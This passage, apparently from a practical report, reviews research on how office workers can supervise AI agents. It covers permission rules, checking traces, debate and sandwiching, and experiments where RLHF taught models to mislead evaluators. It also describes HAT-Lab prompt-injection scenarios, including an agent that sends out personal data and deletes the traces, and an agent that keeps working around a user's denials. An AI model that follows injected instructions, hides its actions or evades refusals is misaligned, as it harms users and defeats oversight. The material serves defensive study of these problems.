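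The rules did so little because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to participants as prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

The following table shows the share of prompts that participants approved for each overreach action. The rules column includes only participants whose rule for that kind of action was "ask".

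| Overreach action | Every action approved by hand | Model sorts first | Rules set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
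| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column somewhat exaggerates the difference, because participants who chose "never" saw no prompts for that kind of action and were probably the most cautious. But this cannot explain the weaker protection overall, since about 60% of the overreach went ahead among all 35 people, including those with "never" rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action by hand.

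Approval fatigue does not obviously explain this either, because people with rules answered fewer prompts (10.9 on average, compared with 18 for those who decided on everything) and still approved more of the overreach. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or that any request that reached them must have passed some check. The experiment did not test these explanations, and Yan does not claim to know the cause.

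Participants with the sorting model approved 46% of the overreach, even though a prompt from this system was itself a warning. They had read that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, and seven of the ten prompts they saw were for overreach. In ordinary use, where nearly every prompt may be harmless, people would have even less reason to be suspicious.

Approving one of these actions was not always a mistake. Most people seem to have been happy for the assistant to call the airport, and someone who buys travel insurance at the agent's suggestion may be glad of it later. Yan judged the actions by whether the original task called for them, which is a stricter standard than whether the user minded. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so comparing these figures with the 13.6% from that experiment can't show that ordinary people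 supervise better than testers.

Some evidence suggests, however, that participants also acted against their own wishes. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read private messages it had not been asked to touch. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that involved a kind of action to which they had answered "never", and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case and others may have clicked without thinking, but Yan's data cannot separate the two.

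None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked two overreach actions without blocking anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Their caution about a blanket ban is understandable, because they did not know what was coming. A supervisor who has just written the task can better judge what it requires. The office manager knows that clearing her inbox doesn't require her bank records, so she can forbid access to them for that task even if she might allow it when preparing a budget.

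Deletion is harder to settle with a rule. The simulated day included moving a promotional email to the trash, which the task required, and permanently deleting an old timesheet, which it did not. Setting deletion to "never" would have blocked both actions, and "allow" would have permitted both. Yan suggests that narrower rules might help, such as ones based on the recipient, the amount or the purpose. A rule that allowed moving things to the trash but forbade permanent deletion would have separated these two cases.

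Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, and Yan found no reliable difference between them. Supervisors therefore can't judge a permission system by how much control they feel they have, nor can employers judge it by asking staff whether they feel in charge of their agents.

The way Yan filled the three groups has a weakness. Yan first assigned people at random, but this left few in the rules group, and Yan later recruited more people for that group alone. Among the first 94 usable participants, only 16 had set rules. Those 16 blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided every action by hand, so the result did not depend on the late recruits. But if the software gave each design an equal chance, 16 out of 94 is surprisingly low. More people may have given up at the extra step of setting rules, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

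The study was also short and simulated. Participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes, and none of their own money or messages were at stake. Setting rules takes time once, and the benefits could grow over weeks, but 18 actions were too few to show that. Including setup, the rules group spent 129 seconds on decisions, compared with 142 for people who approved everything by hand, but the difference was too uncertain to conclude that rules saved time.

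### What experience changes

Practice with an agent changes how people supervise it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

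Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. That may well be true, but part of the shift may simply come from users changing the settings to suit a preference they always had, since Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

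More frequent interruptions also do not show that experienced users catch more harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A supervisor who usefully corrects an agent's approach may still miss a command that would expose her data. The figures do not show that the same people changed as they gained experience, since those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

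Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

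One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after the agent had made many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third said that with three hours left before a deadline, they read nothing, test whether the result works, and ship it. Unlike fatigue, deadlines and the wish to save time can affect the first prompt of the day as well as the fiftieth.

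In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it relies on recognizing which requests are risky. Practitioners know that a request for "sudo" would give the agent an administrator's powers, and 56.1% would never grant it. An office manager may not recognize the word, though she could notice that her agent is requesting permission to pay an invoice when she asked only for a summary of her mail.

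The respondents were volunteers, whom the researchers found largely through professional contacts and social media, and they probably described their own behavior too favorably. Seven in ten said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, although the two groups were different.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals do not prove that a user wants the agent to stop asking, which matters for any product that learns from its users' choices. Someone who has approved the same kind of request 20 times may have been tired or in a hurry. Yan, by contrast, proposes that a system could use repeated decisions to suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. Asking for confirmation is safer than learning silently, but it adds a prompt, and a user who has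 been approving requests by reflex may approve the rule the same way.

A denial generally covers a single action, and agents commonly respond by looking for another way to do the task. This is often what the user wants, but it can make refusals hard to enforce. One interviewee denied several requests while using Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach still respected the refusals. If the office manager refuses to let her agent cancel a client meeting, it might email the client to propose another date instead. She should tell the agent that the meeting must stay as it is, and stop the task if the agent keeps returning to the idea of moving it.

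The practitioners were also willing to set firm limits, at least in a survey. Of the 107, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information. In Yan's study, where participants had to set actual rules, only ten of 35 chose "never" for private information. The office manager can't copy the practitioners' rule about email, because she wants the agent to work on her inbox. She can still leave her bank and private messages unconnected, and use "ask" only for the few actions she is prepared to read about each time.

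## Checking work the supervisor could not have done

A supervisor can often judge work she could not have done herself, because checking a result tends to be easier than producing it. The office manager might need an hour to compare forty flights, but she can confirm her dates on the airline's site in a minute. She can check a total by adding up the column again. In both cases she can find the right answer without relying on the agent.

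A legal argument is harder to check. Suppose the agent writes a memo arguing that a supplier's cancellation fee is unenforceable, and cites four court rulings. She can look up each ruling and confirm that the quotations are real. But to tell whether a later court reversed one of them, or whether the agent left out a fifth that contradicts its argument, she would need to know the field nearly as well as a lawyer who could have written the memo.

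A supervisor can run a program the agent wrote and see whether it works on the cases she tries, but this tells her little about the cases she doesn't try. A wrong security setting is even harder for her to notice. If the agent shares a folder with anyone who has the link, her colleagues can open it just as they could with the correct setting, and nothing looks wrong until a stranger opens it.

### What people catch in a trace

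For many agents, the trace is the main way to check their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and several had helped develop the agent they tested, Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser.

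In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed a log entry listing three items as added to the cart, although the cart held only two.

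Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent misread a price at one of them.

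For the third study the researchers built the specification into a redesigned interface. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = -0.65, which includes a correction for small samples). The 95% confidence interval runs from -1.54 to 0.12, so the results are also compatible with no gain in speed. Across all the tasks, the new interface saved about 12 seconds.

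Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48, too few to mean much. The published averages imply that participants spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the improvement came from accepting two correct answers they had rejected with the old one. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence in that judgement rose from 3.6 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale.

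The green ticks may explain the added confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's trace, ticking any requirement the agent reported meeting, even when it had not. The checklist therefore made the agent's report clearer but did not verify it. The comparison is also limited because all the participants had used agents before, and many did the task themselves in the browser, which may have evened out the results. An office manager would have less practice with agents, but she would be checking a task she had set herself.

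The list of assumptions may be more useful to her than the ticks. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. A user can correct an assumption like this without technical knowledge, but only if she sees it. She can ask any agent to list the assumptions behind its answer, though it may leave some out.

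### Judging with a model's help

Researchers who expect AI systems to surpass their human supervisors have studied a similar problem. One of their methods is sandwiching, an experiment that uses a model more capable at a task than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the model to reach the best judgements they can, without consulting the experts, who only grade the results. If the non-experts come close to expert level, they have found a way to get reliable answers from a model that is not reliable on its own.

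In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified version at Anthropic, with answer keys in place of the experts. On difficult exam questions, people working alone got 57% right, the model alone got at most 66%, and people using the model got 75%. Experts were estimated to get 90%. The researchers left out one participant who did better alone than the model did. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which gave participants feedback on which tactics worked that a supervisor rarely gets.

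An office manager could use some of those tactics. Participants asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions, which helped them spot inconsistencies. They asked for individual facts and definitions before asking for the answer, so that a false answer would not influence them early. For questions about a long story, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. They still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident.

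A more elaborate method is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, point out that such methods assume it is easier to recognize or criticize an answer than to produce one. Their human judges answered questions about stories they could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from a single model that argued for an assigned answer, and 60% with no help. Software marked which quotations came from the story, so the judges could spot invented ones.

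Later studies with people also favoured debate over a single adviser, but accuracy was much lower. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, where guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not rise after advice from one model, but the debate group had started lower and so had more room to improve.

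Carro and colleagues raised accuracy to 65.3% by combining several people's separate judgements and giving more weight to the confident ones. Group discussion after the debate did not help. An office manager who wants a second and third opinion should therefore collect them separately. When weaker AI models judged the debates instead of people, one model improved significantly, but most did not.

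These methods may also work less well as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four tests of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate in that comparison, but success rates fell in all four tests as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Convincing but wrong

Companies commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of or that another model predicts they would. This could teach a model to give correct answers or merely convincing ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long stories and programming problems. After training, people approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, depending on the setup, though it was hardly more often correct. The share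 of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it. In a pilot study, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for the students' approval. After this training, some of the model's incorrect programs passed every test a student wrote for them, which was three to five tests per program.

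In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the training. The software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The model that assigned the rewards did not see the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they fixed one of the story setups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the problem disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with people.

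The critics examined the programming experiment less closely. That experiment also cut off some of the text, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. Wen's team replied there that it stood by its claim and that such cuts are common in practice. The critique leaves serious doubt about whether ordinary training makes models misleading, but the programming result still shows supervisors that a program shaped to pass simple tests can pass them all and be wrong.

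### Checks open to a non-engineer

None of these studies tested a complete checking routine on office staff. The advice below draws on their findings and on ordinary office practice.

A supervisor should write down what an acceptable result looks like before she sees the agent's work. For the Lisbon trip, the office manager might require arrival by the evening of 11 May, a hotel within 15 minutes' walk of the venue, and a total under €900. Without such a list, she may lower her standards to fit what she gets. One participant using Magentic-UI received five of six recipes and decided that was probably good enough. Five may well have been enough, but someone who needed all six would have had to remember the requirement. The office manager should also check each criterion herself on the airline's and hotel's sites.

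Spot checks against sources work well for long lists, but small samples miss rare errors. If one entry in ten is wrong, a random sample of ten has about a 65% chance of including an error. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is only about 10%. It therefore makes sense to check every large payment and sample the rest.

She should also check in both directions. If she picks entries from the finished list and compares them with the receipts, she may find wrong amounts, but she will never find a receipt the agent skipped. To find skipped receipts, she has to pick receipts from the folder and look for them in the list. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this kind of omission when they asked an agent for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section.

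A second model can criticize the work, preferably in a new session without the first agent's explanation. Given the evidence on debate, the office manager should ask for the best case both for and against the result. Each objection should point to a cell, a page or a quotation that she can look up. She should not change her mind just because the critic sounds sure. In the COVID-19 study, when a single adviser argued against people's correct judgements, only 49.3% of those judgements stayed correct. A second model that reads the same documents may also follow any instructions an outsider has planted in them.

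Some work should go to a specialist. To decide which, the supervisor can ask what she could observe that would show the work to be wrong. She can answer easily for the booking but only partly for the legal memo, and for the shared folder she may have no idea where to look. Asking a narrow question can save the specialist time. Someone in IT can quickly answer "Can anyone outside the company open this folder?" A lawyer needs longer to say what a memo has left out, and the office manager should allow for that time before she decides that using the agent is cheaper.

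### Testing an expenses spreadsheet

Cases with known answers are useful when the agent builds something that people will use repeatedly. Suppose the office manager asks for a spreadsheet that calculates how much to repay staff after a trip. The company covers hotels up to €150 a night, dinners up to €40 each, and taxis in full. She cannot read the formulas, but she can work out five simple claims by hand, enter them, and see whether the spreadsheet gives the same amounts.

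| Test claim | Correct repayment | Spreadsheet's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, one night, €120 | €120 | €120 |
| Hotel, one night, €180 | €150 | €150 |
| Dinner, €32 | €32 | €32 |
| Dinner, €55 | €40 | €40 |
| Taxi, €24 | €24 | €24 |
| Total | €366 | €366 |

The spreadsheet passes every test, including those on both sides of each limit, but its hotel formula is wrong. It caps repayment at €150 per stay, regardless of the number of nights. An employee who stays three nights at €140 should get back €420, but the spreadsheet calculates €150. The tests could not reveal this because both hotel claims were for a single night, for which the wrong and right formulas give the same answer.

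The agent's formula for the total could have another fault. If it added up only the first five rows, the total would be correct during the test but wrong as soon as someone entered a sixth claim.

More tests like the first five would not help. The office manager needs to think about how real claims differ from her test claims. They might have a different number of nights or currency, a refund, a blank field or a much longer list. She can ask a second model what kinds of claims her tests leave out. She loses only a minute on a pointless suggestion, and she can work out the answer to a good one herself.

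She could also enter last quarter's claims and compare the results with what the company paid. Forty old claims would expose the fault in the total, and they would expose the hotel fault if anyone had stayed more than one night within the limit. Where the figures differ, the mistake may be in the old payment.

She should keep some of these cases from the agent until it has finished. If she includes all of them in her request, the agent may adjust the formulas until those cases come out right, and passing them will then be much weaker evidence that the formulas will handle the next claim correctly.

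A spreadsheet that calculates every claim correctly may still be unsafe to use. If it will hold employees' bank details and the agent has made it accessible to anyone with the link, she won't discover that by entering test claims. She should have someone in IT check the sharing settings before anyone enters a real account number.

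## Noticing that an agent has been manipulated

Checking a result against written criteria catches mistakes, but a manipulated result may meet every criterion. Suppose the office manager's agent recommends a hotel that is within her budget and twelve minutes' walk from the Lisbon venue. The agent ranked it first because the hotel's web page contained hidden instructions for AI assistants to do so. She checks the distance and the price. Both are correct, so she has no reason to look at the hotels the agent ranked lower, and she books the room.

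### Why it is harder to spot than a suspicious email

Many office workers have had training about phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. These emails arrive uninvited, often from an unfamiliar address, and the reader can ask whether one is safe before she does anything. Someone supervising an agent has set the task herself and is waiting for the result. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that delegation replaces the question "Is this safe?" with "Is this done?" The attacker also deceives the agent rather than contacting her, and the agent passes the deception on in the same window and tone as the rest of its work.

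The output tends to look normal as well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible failure. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They felt about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. These were ordinary defects, whereas an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has a reason to make the output look normal.

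Li and colleagues measured how often people notice that something is wrong with a manipulated agent. They did not test people on the same deceptions in emails, so the comparison with phishing remains unproven.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), with a working mail program, realistic documents and a separate agent for each task. They recruited 303 people online, and each did three of the nine tasks. The researchers put a manipulation in every task, and these manipulations worked 98.9% of the time in trial runs with the chosen model.

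In five of the nine scenarios, the agent read hidden or misleading instructions in a job advertisement, an applicant's CV, a patient's questionnaire, a code sample or a web page. Three scenarios corrupted the information the agent kept. In one, a false guide among its reference documents led it to recommend malicious software. In another, it copied private health details from one booking into the next. In the third, an email made it send out personal data and delete the traces. In the last of the nine scenarios, a false description of a travel tool made the agent add $10 to a rival company's fare when it compared prices.

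Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The questionnaire for a task asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and the researchers counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | What participants saw | Stated group size | Group size in the results | Rate of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One notice at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
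| Persistent | A small icon and warning with every reply | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting | A dialog that stopped the work at a suspicious output until the user responded | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

The questionnaire then asked those who had noticed something to describe it. Participants correctly described the manipulation in only 2.7% of tasks done with the static notice, compared with 17.2% of those done with the interrupting warning. Both percentages are of all tasks, including those in which the participant noticed nothing.

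The two columns of group sizes do not match, although both add up to 303. Li and colleagues state that they assigned people at random and got three nearly equal groups, but their results tables list 183, 60 and 60 people, without explaining the change. Random assignment makes the groups comparable. If more people ended up in the first group some other way, they may have differed from the rest in more than the warning they saw. The rise from 8.6% to 20% is too large to attribute to chance, but the mismatch makes it less certain that the warning caused all of it.

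The researchers also describe 8.6% as a share of participants, but the numbers fit a share of tasks. No whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%, but 47 of their 549 tasks does. Elsewhere the researchers count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. So with the static notice, people saw nothing odd in more than nine out of ten manipulated tasks, but this doesn't mean that more than nine in ten people never noticed anything.

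The 8.6% figure may overstate how often people notice manipulation. Someone who was unsure about an ordinary error counted as noticing, and the experiment included no unmanipulated tasks to show how often people report oddities anyway. The published sample of the questionnaire also goes on to reveal the manipulation and ask how serious it was, so anyone who read that after one task had reason to be suspicious during the next. On the other hand, participants may have been less alert than they would be in real use, because the tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on their tasks and none of their own money or data was at stake.

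### Which warnings helped

The static notice resembled the consent banners on websites, and only 24% of the people who got it noticed it. The other two warnings did better, but the difference between them (20% and 25%) could be due to chance. The researchers had planted the manipulations themselves, so they knew when the interrupting warning should appear. A real product would have to detect suspicious output on its own, and would sometimes interrupt for no reason or fail to interrupt when it should. Even with the interrupting warning, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks.

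The interruption helped more on some tasks than on others. For the cover letters, the share of people who noticed the manipulation rose from 6.3% with the static notice to 40% with the dialog, and for web research it rose from 9.8% to 50%. For email it rose only from 9.3% to 15%, and for choosing transport from 7.9% to 15%. These figures are rough because, judging by the published group sizes, about 20 people did each task with the dialog.

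Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Participants could find the odd spelling in the manipulated cover letter by rereading it. They could discover that the agent had inflated a fare only by getting the price from the other company. In the email task, the agent had deleted the messages that would have exposed it. If this explanation is right, a general reminder to be careful would do little to help the office manager with her hotel search. A warning that showed her the hidden passage on the hotel's page would let her judge the passage herself.

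Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw the persistent or interrupting warning but missed the manipulation often said afterwards that they trusted AI systems more. One said the alerts "improved my overall sense of safety".

### Whether technical experts do worse

The researchers also report what they call an "Expert's Paradox". With the static notice, technical experts noticed something in 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%), and everyone else did in 33 of 342 (9.6%).

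Li and colleagues give no statistical test for this difference. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.24, so if experts and others were equally good at noticing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Experts also did slightly worse than others with the persistent warning (18.4% against 21.5%) and the interrupting one (22.2% against 26.5%). Combining all three comparisons still gives a p-value of about 0.17. Both calculations treat every task as independent, although each person did three, so they probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

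The definition of "expert" is also a problem. The experts in the results total 119, exactly the number of people who gave IT or technical work as their occupation. An IT technician reviewing a patient's questionnaire would therefore count as an expert, while a doctor would count as a general user. The researchers also gave the coding and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the experts probably did a different mix of tasks from everyone else, and some manipulations were easier to see than others.

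The largest reported gap between experts and general users was in the two coding tasks. Experts noticed something 0% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for general users. But if the researchers followed their own rules, those general users also had a relevant background, and the groups must have been small.

With the static notice, the data are consistent with technical experts doing anywhere from seven or eight percentage points worse than other people to about two points better, but not with their doing much better. A company should therefore not assume that its IT staff would notice a manipulated agent that its accountants would miss.

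Participants' self-assessments predicted no better who would notice a problem. Three-quarters said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems in AI output. With the static notice, people with high confidence noticed something 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the rest. People who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than those who checked less. Those who had heard of or experienced problems with AI, or were unsure whether they had, noticed something more often than those who had not (9.5% against 5.0%).

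Li and colleagues think a "security mindset" protects people, because participants who said they relied on their personal judgement noticed something 19.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for all participants. But participants were asked what they had relied on only after the task, and someone who has just spotted an error is more likely to say she used her own judgement. The result therefore doesn't show that telling staff to be sceptical would make them notice more.

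### Practice and reported caution

Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" in which people learn by encountering harmless attacks. They report that over 90% of the participants who noticed a manipulation under the persistent or interrupting warning said they would be more cautious in future. That figure excludes participants who noticed nothing, who presumably need the practice most. Participants were also asked after a questionnaire had told them about the manipulations, when "yes" was the natural answer.

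The researchers did not run a test that could show whether practice improves detection. A person can be more cautious and still miss the next attack. They would have had to bring people back, give them new manipulations mixed with honest tasks, and compare them with people who had not practised. They would also have had to count false alarms, since someone who suspects everything catches every attack but gets little use from her agent.

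*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people's reported caution can differ from their observed caution. Its 45 participants used chatbots, not agents, for two weeks. A second AI model checked every reply for problems such as overconfidence or invented facts. In the first week it recorded its findings without showing them, and in the second week it displayed a warning under each flagged reply.

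Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. The researchers also counted how often people used their next message after a flagged reply to ask for a source, check a fact, or challenge the chatbot. This rose from 8.7% in the first week to 10.8% in the second, but the change was not reliable when the researchers compared each person's two weeks (p = 0.321). Challenges and corrections became more common, but requests for sources became rarer.

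The chat logs would not record someone looking up a claim elsewhere, but participants did not report doing that more often during the second week either. On average, they reported practicing all five of the survey's checking habits less, though the decrease was statistically reliable only for seeking other viewpoints. Some seem to have left the checking to the tool. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", much as the alerts in HAT-Lab had reassured people who missed the attack.

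### Websites that manipulate the user or the agent

An agent can also encounter manipulation aimed at people. Many websites use dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data or a false claim that only two rooms are left. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of these designs on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, one per site.

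Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. They did not know that the study was about manipulation. The researchers showed them a recording of the agent so that its behaviour would be the same for everyone. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting the recording play and rejected them by skipping.

Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when acting alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Each of these figures is based on about 11 people.

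Some of the improvement belongs to the agent. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 designs and had stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings went the same way, a participant could avoid most of the manipulations just by letting the video play. The five designs that Operator referred to the user show more about what oversight achieved:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
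|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to share personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |

Oversight probably helped people catch some manipulations here, especially preselected settings and trick questions. But in the other three tasks, people still accepted half or more of the manipulation. Several participants treated registration as normal because so many real sites require it, and they continued to do so when an agent was involved.

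According to Tang and colleagues, people often avoided a manipulation without recognizing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a sensible rule for someone who doesn't know what to look for. However, participants in the experiment lost nothing by skipping a video, while the office manager who stops her agent still needs to book a hotel.

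People saw less when they watched the agent than when they did a task alone. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. This difference could be due to chance, but the interviews also support it. Several people looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said, "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site, saw that they might be too small, and said she would not have bought them.

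Participants also found oversight tiring. The screen showed the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice; one assumed it had picked the cheapest product but could not tell. Working out what the agent was doing left them with less attention for what the website was doing.

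Participants were glad to let the agent fill in forms and find settings but wanted to make purchases and choose between good options themselves. The experiment tested only this one way of overseeing an agent. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares several.

One participant wanted the agent to present its top three choices and let her decide. The office manager could ask for three hotels, with a link and a reason for each, so that she sees at least some alternatives. But an agent manipulated by a hotel's hidden text might list that hotel with two poor alternatives, so she should also check the booking site's own list for hotels the agent left out.

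## What training changes and what it does not

Knowledge, confidence, performance when the AI is right, and detection of its errors are separate outcomes, and a course can improve one without improving the others. If the office manager takes a course before her company gives her an agent, she may learn what a prompt injection is, feel more confident, and get better work out of an agent that is functioning well, but still book the manipulated hotel.

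Most of the evidence comes from people who took advice from a chatbot rather than supervising an agent. Many were doctors, who are not engineers but have expertise of their own.

### Knowledge

Courses most easily raise people's own estimate of what they know. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge et al., 2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word of a sentence, imitate sample answers, and choose between two replies to earn a higher reward. Some of the material covers persuasion, such as how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details.

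The researchers recruited US adults online in December 2025 and analysed results from 274 of them. About half took the tutorial, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then rated their own AI literacy on ten items. The tutorial group averaged 55.2 points out of 70 and the video group 51.4, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation.

Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped to choose a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of giving in (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99). That would lower a 32% chance of paying to about 22%. So a short lesson changed what people did as well as what they said about themselves. But the upper end of the interval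 is close to 1, which would mean no effect, and participants knew they would not lose real money.

People who rated their literacy higher were no better at resisting the chatbots (p = 0.72), and Fan and colleagues found no sign that the tutorial worked by raising those ratings. An employer who evaluated the course with the same questionnaire would have seen a clear gain, but could not have used the scores to predict who would hand over money.

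The tutorial also made people less willing to give to the charity and to take the promoted hotel. Fan and colleagues concede that it may have taught people to resist legitimate advice as well as manipulation. They are somewhat encouraged that, in the hotel scenario, people who had taken the tutorial rated the chatbot as more truthful than those who had not. But by their own count, that chatbot relied most on biased information and claims of scarcity, so the higher rating does not clearly show better judgement.

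### Confidence

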